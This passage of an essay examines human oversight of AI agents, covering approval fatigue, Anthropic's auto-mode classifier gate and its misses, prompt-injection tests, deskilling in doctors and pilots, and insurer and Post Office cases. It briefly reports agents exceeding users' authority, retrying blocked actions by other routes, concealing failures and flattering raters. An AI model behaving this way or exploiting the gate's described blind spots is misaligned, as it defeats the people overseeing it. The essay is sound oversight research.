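Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption, so the study deserves scrutiny beyond its headline figures. The testers were paid and weren't working on their own projects, so they lacked the reason to stop that a developer has when a command would delete a folder she has spent a month on. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people as they tire. If hasty testers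 got through more prompts, their haste could explain part of the fall.

Anthropic's August article also gives only catch rates, not how often auto mode or the testers wrongly blocked safe commands.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which people did much better. In it, 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, had only 18 prompts to answer, and met an unrequested action in more than a third of them. A developer whose one dangerous command comes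 after fifty harmless ones has none of these advantages. The 13.6% may therefore be a fair estimate of what people achieve with today's coding prompts, but it is probably not a limit on human attention in general.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm, users chose their own mode, and the comparison excluded unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manually approved ones, for instance because blocked attempts triggered flags, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 6.3).

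### What the gate checks and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how the gate works. Actions that can't change anything run at once, and so do commands the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also run, because developers keep earlier versions of their files and can review or undo the changes. Everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which runs a quick check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the classifier checks it again with written reasoning.

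The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might plant instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person for approval.

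In Anthropic's tests, the quick judgement alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its employees' work. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but it let more dangerous actions through. The full gate missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so attentive people can catch such actions.

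In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. The agent then overwrites the project's history, and the classifier treats the vague instruction as permission. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Yan cites a separate stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also let agents exceed their authority in some cases when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

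Auto mode did well in tests against outside attackers, but the models themselves, rather than the gate, provided nearly all of the protection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off.

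### Reviewing fewer prompts

One response to approval fatigue is to keep the person and send her fewer prompts. Suppose a developer gets 400 prompts in a long session, of which 20 are dangerous and spread evenly. If she reviews all 400 and her catch rate follows Anthropic's study, she meets 2.5 dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 17.5 in the other 350. She catches

2.5 × 0.17 + 17.5 × 0.05 ≈ 1.3.

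Now suppose the escalation rule, which weighs the likely loss against the cost of a review, selects 40 prompts that include 12 of the dangerous commands. She never reaches the fiftieth prompt, so her catch rate stays at 17%, and she catches

12 × 0.17 ≈ 2.0.

She catches about 50% more dangerous commands while reviewing a tenth as many prompts. But the prompts must be well chosen. On average, 40 prompts chosen at random would contain only two dangerous commands, and she would catch a third of one. For her to catch more than she would by reviewing everything, the 40 must include at least eight.

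Both results are bad because at least 18 of the 20 dangerous commands still go through. A larger gain would have to come from reading each prompt better. If she used to spend 20 seconds on each of 400 prompts, she can spend over three minutes on each of 40 in the same time. If that raised her catch rate to 50%, she would catch six dangerous commands. Breaks, rotation and planted errors might also help keep the rate up.

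Yan's experiment suggests that people may not use the extra time well. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group asked about every action. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the other group's 59.6%. The gap may be due to chance, and 18 prompts are too few for much fatigue to build up. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested help, since most let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, removing most of the harmless prompts didn't make people noticeably better at refusing unrequested actions.

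### Watching instead of approving

A developer who stops approving each action can still supervise the agent by watching and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. It argues that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

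The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that these users have stopped paying attention, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And a person can only interrupt an action that is still running, so a command that deletes a database may finish before they have read it.

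This kind of supervision is also easier in programming than elsewhere, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a developer can run the code to see whether it works. The purchasing officer can't test a glove contract before signing it.

### Plans, batches and rare serious cases

Asking people to approve something larger than a single command also reduces prompts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can study a project but can't edit it until the developer approves a plan. She decides once, before the work starts, after reading a plan in ordinary language. People already focus on planning. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it.

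A plan can't include what nobody has thought of yet. Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying within their permissions. Agents also try other methods after a refusal, so a developer who rejects one command may soon see another with the same effect. The officer could approve a sensible plan to "restock gloves from the cheapest approved supplier" and still end up with 800 cartons.

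Reviewing in batches moves the decision to the end of the work. Nuro, a company that builds self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. In the morning, engineers review the finished pull requests together and can reject them before they reach the shared code. The officer could likewise review a hundred routine reorders at once, sorted by how far each quantity is from last month's, with the gloves at the top. But a review at the end can't undo some actions an agent takes while working, such as sending confidential files to an outside service.

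Agents can therefore still ask for approval before each irreversible action. These actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions through Anthropic's public service, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about these would produce eight prompts per thousand actions. Claude estimated this from single actions, without seeing what happened later, so the true share could be higher. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in each prompt whether the user could undo the action, since two commands of the same type can differ greatly in how reversible they are.

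*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, shows how such a division can work. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but they need approval to submit a computing job or write elsewhere in the user's home folder. The restriction on writing elsewhere helps keep the approval requirement for jobs in place, because an agent that could edit its own configuration without approval might remove that requirement.

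Someone still has to decide in advance which cases are routine, and people seem reluctant to do so. A third group in Yan's experiment set their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked 97 of 245 unrequested actions, fewer than either of the other groups, though they felt just as much in control. The broad categories may explain some of the reluctance. But no permitted task required private data, and most people still chose "ask" rather than "never" for reading it.

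### Replacing the approver or changing the question

Anthropic would let the gate handle most approvals. According to its documentation, it has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the latest version of Claude Code. Its argument is strongest when the gate is compared with how people actually use prompts, since a gate that misses 11% or 17% of dangerous commands is much better than a reviewer who misses 86%. The argument is weaker for people who examine every action carefully. Anthropic said in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and in August it still advised people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

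Brandwine, one of Amazon's security leaders, supports part of this argument. He says that people who must approve agents' actions repeatedly start well, but that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would rely more on limits and accountability than on a model that judges each action. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, every agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software narrows these further for each task. Each agent also has its own identity in the logs, and the person who deployed it answers for what it does. This accountability gives employees a reason to set limits carefully, but not a chance to stop a particular action.

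Amazon has also kept human review. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes outages that the company's internal documents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It still added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because a senior engineer examining one proposed change has a very different task from a developer answering her hundredth prompt of the day.

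The arrangements leave different decisions to the person.

| Arrangement | What she still decides | What goes ahead without her |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Each command, if she reads it | Actions that her rules already allow |
| Automated gate | The task, the gate's rules and the cases it hands back | Every command that the gate allows |
| Approval of plans | The approach, before work starts | The steps that carry it out |
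| Review of batches | Whether to accept the finished work | Everything the agent does on the way |
| Approval of rare serious cases | Actions in the categories that someone chose in advance | Harmful actions in any other category |

A developer can combine several of these. Anthropic describes how to require human approval for pull requests and for sending code to a shared project, while auto mode handles the rest. Claude Code then stops for those actions in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other prompts. The developer might see three prompts a day instead of a hundred, at the moments when her work first affects other people. The classifier would be the main check on dangerous commands, and she would decide what she is willing to release to her colleagues, which she probably knows better than the classifier does. But Yan's participants approved nearly half of the unrequested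 actions even when most of their prompts deserved a closer look, so a company that adopts this arrangement should still measure how often its developers refuse changes they should refuse.

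## Keeping the skill needed to disagree

A purchasing officer who sensibly defers to her AI agent on routine orders also stops doing the work that taught her to recognize a bad one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem among industrial plant operators and pilots in *Ironies of Automation*. By an irony, she meant a result directly opposite to what people might expect.

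### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps the tasks that are too difficult to automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

An operator who has only watched a plant for a long time loses practice and may perform like a beginner again. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. Her knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get that feel.

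When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, perhaps in an unusual way, so she needs more skill than average at a time when she has less.

Watching closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

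Better automation makes the problem worse. If the officer reviews 80 orders a day and 2% are wrong, she sees eight wrong orders in a five-day week. If the agent improves and only 0.02% are wrong, she sees one about every twelve weeks, and it will probably be harder to recognise than most of the old ones. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

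She also worried about the next generation. Many people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, but their successors wouldn't have. An officer who negotiated with suppliers for fifteen years can lose that skill, and her replacement may never learn it.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226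 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). The fall was about 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

Lost practice doesn't easily explain this. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, and they still did at least 80% as many examinations without AI as before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, the doctors could still find adenomas but weren't looking as hard, and a refresher course might not help much.

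The AI may also not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the later patients may have differed in other ways. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found unaided before the AI arrived. That could mean the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

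A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate but less well validated. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no clear change for the inexperienced doctors between the first and last periods.

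Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might therefore be temporary. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill. By a rough calculation from its uncertainty range, the experienced doctors' later rate could have been as low as 23%.

Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Doctors may well do worse when they don't have an AI they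 have come to expect, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak so far.

### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots have long worked with extensive automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various systems switched off. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though few practised these skills without automation. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error.

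The researchers also secretly disabled the failure warnings and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An officer might similarly sense that an order is odd without knowing what to check next.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This suggests that people keep their skills better if they follow what the automation is doing, though it is only a correlation among 16 people. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots' manual flying skills may also be less reliable than this small sample suggests. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills.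 The navigation results are more worrying for the officer, whose work is nearly all thinking.

### Learning a skill with AI help

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new skill in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers write programs with Trio, a Python library new to them, and let half use an AI chat assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time. The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which people also need to be able to do to supervise a coding agent. While working, participants without AI ran into three times as many errors, PPC Land reports, and solving these may have taught them more.

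How people used the assistant seems to matter. Those who had it write code and then checked that they understood the result scored 86% on the quiz, the highest of any group. But they chose to work this way, so they may have been the most diligent to begin with, and only 26 people had the assistant. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it shows that people learned less in one sitting but doesn't show that they would be worse engineers a year later.

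Other studies also found that results varied with how people used AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. For most of them, signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, but this association did not appear for users on the rosters of two elite contests.

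*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell how AI affects learning across whole professions. Data on AI use cover millions of people but mostly reflect skills they already had. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. The paper doesn't claim current evidence proves that AI is eroding learning at scale.

### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

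Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, someone who mainly approves an agent's work gets less practice at looking for evidence and considering alternatives, and gradually becomes worse at both. They add that developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent, which creates a feedback loop that didn't exist in the plants Bainbridge described.

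Suppose the company that sells the purchasing agent trains it on officers' approvals. An alert officer sends back an order whose summary leaves out the unit. A tired one approves it because it reads well, and the company records that as a success. If 20 orders are wrong, an officer who catches half of them adds 10 false successes to the records, and one who catches a tenth adds 18. Training then favours short, confident summaries that are easy to approve, so officers check even less. This can happen without the company intending it, as long as it measures approval and assumes that approved orders are correct.

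Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility, and the evidence covers only parts of it. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and tests in which agents concealed their own failures. An agent that could predict what a person won't inspect might put its failures there. A company should probably look for the loop before using approvals for training, which it could do by comparing the approvals with later checks of the same orders.

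Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent needs someone to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and cite users' own accounts of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They are right that the tools differ, and their warning is plausible, but for agents it is still mostly a prediction. Neither kind of evidence measures whether an officer misses more wrong orders after six months with an agent, and the Norwegian doctors had no clear loss after a long period with AI.

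Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since several of their own proposals are tools, including approval in batches. But they object that an explanation only helps someone who can still judge it, and that no screen design prevents fatigue in a long session. The mixed results on explanations support their objection. In Anthropic's study, however, its automated gate stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Where a program detects danger that well, improving it would probably protect a developer more than retraining her. It would help the purchasing officer less, because the reasons to refuse a purchase include complaints from surgeons that no program has received.

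Some people also think oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that rules require oversight now, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. They add that training on human ratings can't fix the problem if the raters are worn out. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good reason not to count on alignment yet. Their point about rules is weaker, because a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. Partial alignment could make Bainbridge's problem worse, because the officer would see fewer failures and still have to recognise the rare one.

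### Practice without AI, breaks and rotation

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, argues that employers should require such practice. Aviation already has such rules. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years is still allowed to fly alone by sight, but the right to fly by instruments, which takes more thought, lapses after six months.

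Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study compared doctors who kept practising unaided with doctors who didn't, so the evidence for unaided practice as a remedy is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. The pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when their instruments failed, possibly because airline training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and that it is odd to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on them in situations the procedures don't cover. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, similarly argue that training and procedures can worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

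The officer's practice would therefore have to include the thinking to be useful. Once a week, she could work out how many gloves the wards need, get quotes and choose a supplier before seeing what the agent would have done. Some of these orders should be unusual. This might take two hours, but the results would also help the hospital decide when she should defer to the agent.

Breaks restore attention but not knowledge. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display supports taking breaks, as does the fall in catch rate over long sessions in Anthropic's study. Neither result shows how long a break should be or whether the catch rate recovers afterwards.

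Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The Polish centres did something similar by switching the AI on and off by date, and detection still fell, which weakly suggests that alternating days may not be enough. Rotation also takes time, because the person who takes over has to learn what is going on, as Bainbridge's operators did before their shifts. Still, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, breaks and rotation don't depend on a tired person noticing that she is tired.

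### Planted errors and surveillance

A hospital can measure its officer's catch rate by planting errors. The software shows her a false order among the real ones, perhaps with cartons in place of boxes, and stops it from reaching the supplier if she approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Researchers have successfully measured performance with planted errors, including in Anthropic's study and the trials with doctors, but those experiments didn't test whether planting errors keeps people alert over months.

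The hospital would need to plant many errors. If the officer catches 10 of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%, but planting 100 errors at one each working day takes twenty weeks. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, since she might catch every obvious mistake and miss the subtle ones that the agent makes.

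Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If the officer sees 80 real orders a day and 2% are wrong, one planted error a day would increase the number of wrong orders she sees by about 60%. She might then start refusing good orders. Telling her after each planted error that it was deliberate should help.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long people spend on each review, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Bainbridge mentions a similar suggestion from 1981, that computers monitor operators' eye movements to check that they were looking at the right instruments.

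Surveillance can also spoil the measurement. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. An officer who must spend at least a minute on each order can leave it open on her screen for a minute while she answers email. If a low score could hurt her chances of promotion, she also has a reason to hide that she is tired, which is what the hospital most needs to know. A large company could report only team averages to managers. A hospital with one purchasing officer can't do this, so she would have to trust its promise to keep the results out of her appraisal.

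## Authority, blame and the cost of saying no

The purchasing officer may approve an order she thinks is wrong, because rejecting it would be worse for her than letting it through. This can happen even if she is rested, keeps up her skills, isn't appraised on her catch rate, and is allowed to reject any order.

### What a refusal costs the person who makes it

An organisation can discourage refusal without forbidding it. The hospital might expect the officer to clear 80 orders a day, although a rejection takes far longer than an approval. Its software might accept an order with one click but require a written justification for an override. Her manager's weekly report lists every late delivery but not the 800 cartons that never came, because a mistake she prevents leaves nothing to count. And people will blame her if she rejects a good order and the wards run short, whereas if she approves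 a bad one, she can say that she followed the system the hospital bought.

Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that an order is wrong. Approving a wrong order costs the hospital €10,000, and blocking a good one costs it €1,000. Approving this order would therefore cost the hospital €4,000 on average and rejecting it would cost €600, so the hospital would want her to reject it. The same is true of any order with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being wrong.

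Her own costs are different. Rejecting an order means half an hour of paperwork, plus three hours of explaining the delay if the order was good. If she approves a wrong order, there is a one in four chance that someone traces it to her, and she then spends two hours explaining it. Rejecting this order costs her 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3 hours on average, and approving it costs her 0.4 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.2 hours. If *q* is the chance that the order is wrong, rejecting it is cheaper for her only if

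*q* × 0.5 > 0.5 + (1 − *q*) × 3.

No value of *q* satisfies this. Even if she were certain the order was wrong, rejecting it would take her as much time as approving it.

These numbers are invented, and many officers would reject the order anyway because they care about the patients. But the hospital would then be relying on each officer to act against her own interests several times a day. If she approved the order despite noticing the problem, her approval would look just like automation bias in the log. A clearer explanation or a traffic light wouldn't change her decision, because she already knows about the problem.

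### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Two lawsuits against American health insurers concern this kind of review. In both, the disputed outputs count against paying for a patient's care, so a reviewer who rejects one costs the employer money.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna uses to compare the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. The main finding, as summarised in Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, was that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

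Cigna disputes this. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The patients say the doctors rubber-stamped batches of denials.

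The two sides agree that the system picked out claims for denial and that doctors signed them off, but they disagree about how much review took place, and no court has decided that yet. The judge dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves, because they couldn't point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to cover the services or prohibited a system like PxDx. He allowed some of them to proceed with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026 and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that patients asked a California federal court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million members, which fits this case's timetable.

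Neither side's summary describes what consequences a doctor faced for disagreeing with the system. The case is better evidence of how little time a review may take than of why reviewers accept the system's output.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth is more about incentives. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, based on similar patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage. The health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where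 It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

If that is accurate, the target left very little room for judgement. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to the average across patients, someone with 100 such patients could let only four of them stay five days longer than projected, unless others left early.

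UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that only doctors deny coverage, and that they decide each case on Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It employs about 122 such doctors. Around 2,000 care coordinators, whom the company describes as mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and must send doubtful cases to a doctor.

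Even on this account, the tool could influence the result. UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, and at each review they either extend the stay or refer the case to a doctor. A doctor who never saw the projection could still receive a case earlier because of it. If coordinators also had a target tied to the projection, they would have a reason to refer patients whose stays they might otherwise have extended.

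The court hasn't decided whether any of this happened. In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, the surviving claims concern the company's contracts with its members, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order leaves open whether nH Predict made them. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over records back to November 2017 on how care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, along with documents from its internal AI Review Board. If there was a target and staff were penalized for missing it, those records should show it. The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The tool may not have caused the increase,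 since naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time. The plaintiffs must ask the court to approve a class by 31 December 2026, and the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets the trial-ready date at around 6 December 2027.

A widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is weaker than it sounds. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that it comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, two of every 1,000 denials were appealed. Patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the overturned denials are weak evidence about the other 998.

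### The Post Office's accounts

Courts and a public inquiry have examined the British Post Office's Horizon system, so it shows more clearly how an organisation can make people accept a figure they doubt. Horizon was accounting software, with no AI, that the state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Contractors called sub-postmasters ran many of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing.

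At the end of each trading period, a sub-postmaster had to sign off her accounts in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, before she could begin the next period. In 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that she could settle a shortfall on screen but not dispute it. To dispute one, she had to ring a helpline. If she signed, she accepted a debt that might not exist, and the Post Office could later prosecute her for false accounting. If she refused, she couldn't go on trading normally. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, many of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

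Fraser also found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament overturned many of the convictions by law in 2024. A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew or should have known that the earlier version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the data were always accurate. The first volume covers the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. Williams left the question of who was responsible to a later volume.

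These findings are far firmer than anything yet established against the insurers. The sub-postmasters were also in a worse position than the officer, because a false figure could bankrupt them personally. But many of them had good reason to doubt the figure, and accepting it was still the easiest thing to do.

### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the sub-postmasters protected Horizon's reputation for years. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

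One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators acted on what they could see and made the accident worse, and they received much of the blame. Elish's evidence consists of cases like this one, so it shows how operators can come to be blamed but not how often this happens, and operators are sometimes at fault.

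AI agents could make this more common. Mitchell and colleagues observe that users now bear almost the entire burden of oversight. Users are told, in guidelines and on-screen messages, to check and audit what an agent produces, but they are given almost no means of doing so. If something goes wrong, the company can cite those messages in its defense.

The officer's payoffs, in which following the machine protects her, are compatible with the moral crumple zone because the two describe blame for different events. When a routine order goes wrong, "the system recommended it" is usually a good enough answer. After a disaster, investigators look for the person who approved the order. She handles hundreds of routine orders and perhaps never a disaster, so the routine ones probably shape her habits.

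If a wrong approval meant 20 hours of explaining instead of two, she would start rejecting orders at about a 44% chance of a mistake. Blaming her more in this way helps only if she can tell which orders are doubtful. Otherwise, she would just reject more orders of every kind.

### Green's objection to requiring oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, and that asking it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable.

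Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that often misjudges people with irregular incomes. Critics object, and the agency promises that a caseworker will review every decision. This promise allows the agency to buy the algorithm despite the objection. The caseworker then misses most of the errors, and when one becomes a scandal, the agency blames her. Green argues that without the promise, the agency would have had to fix the algorithm or do without it.

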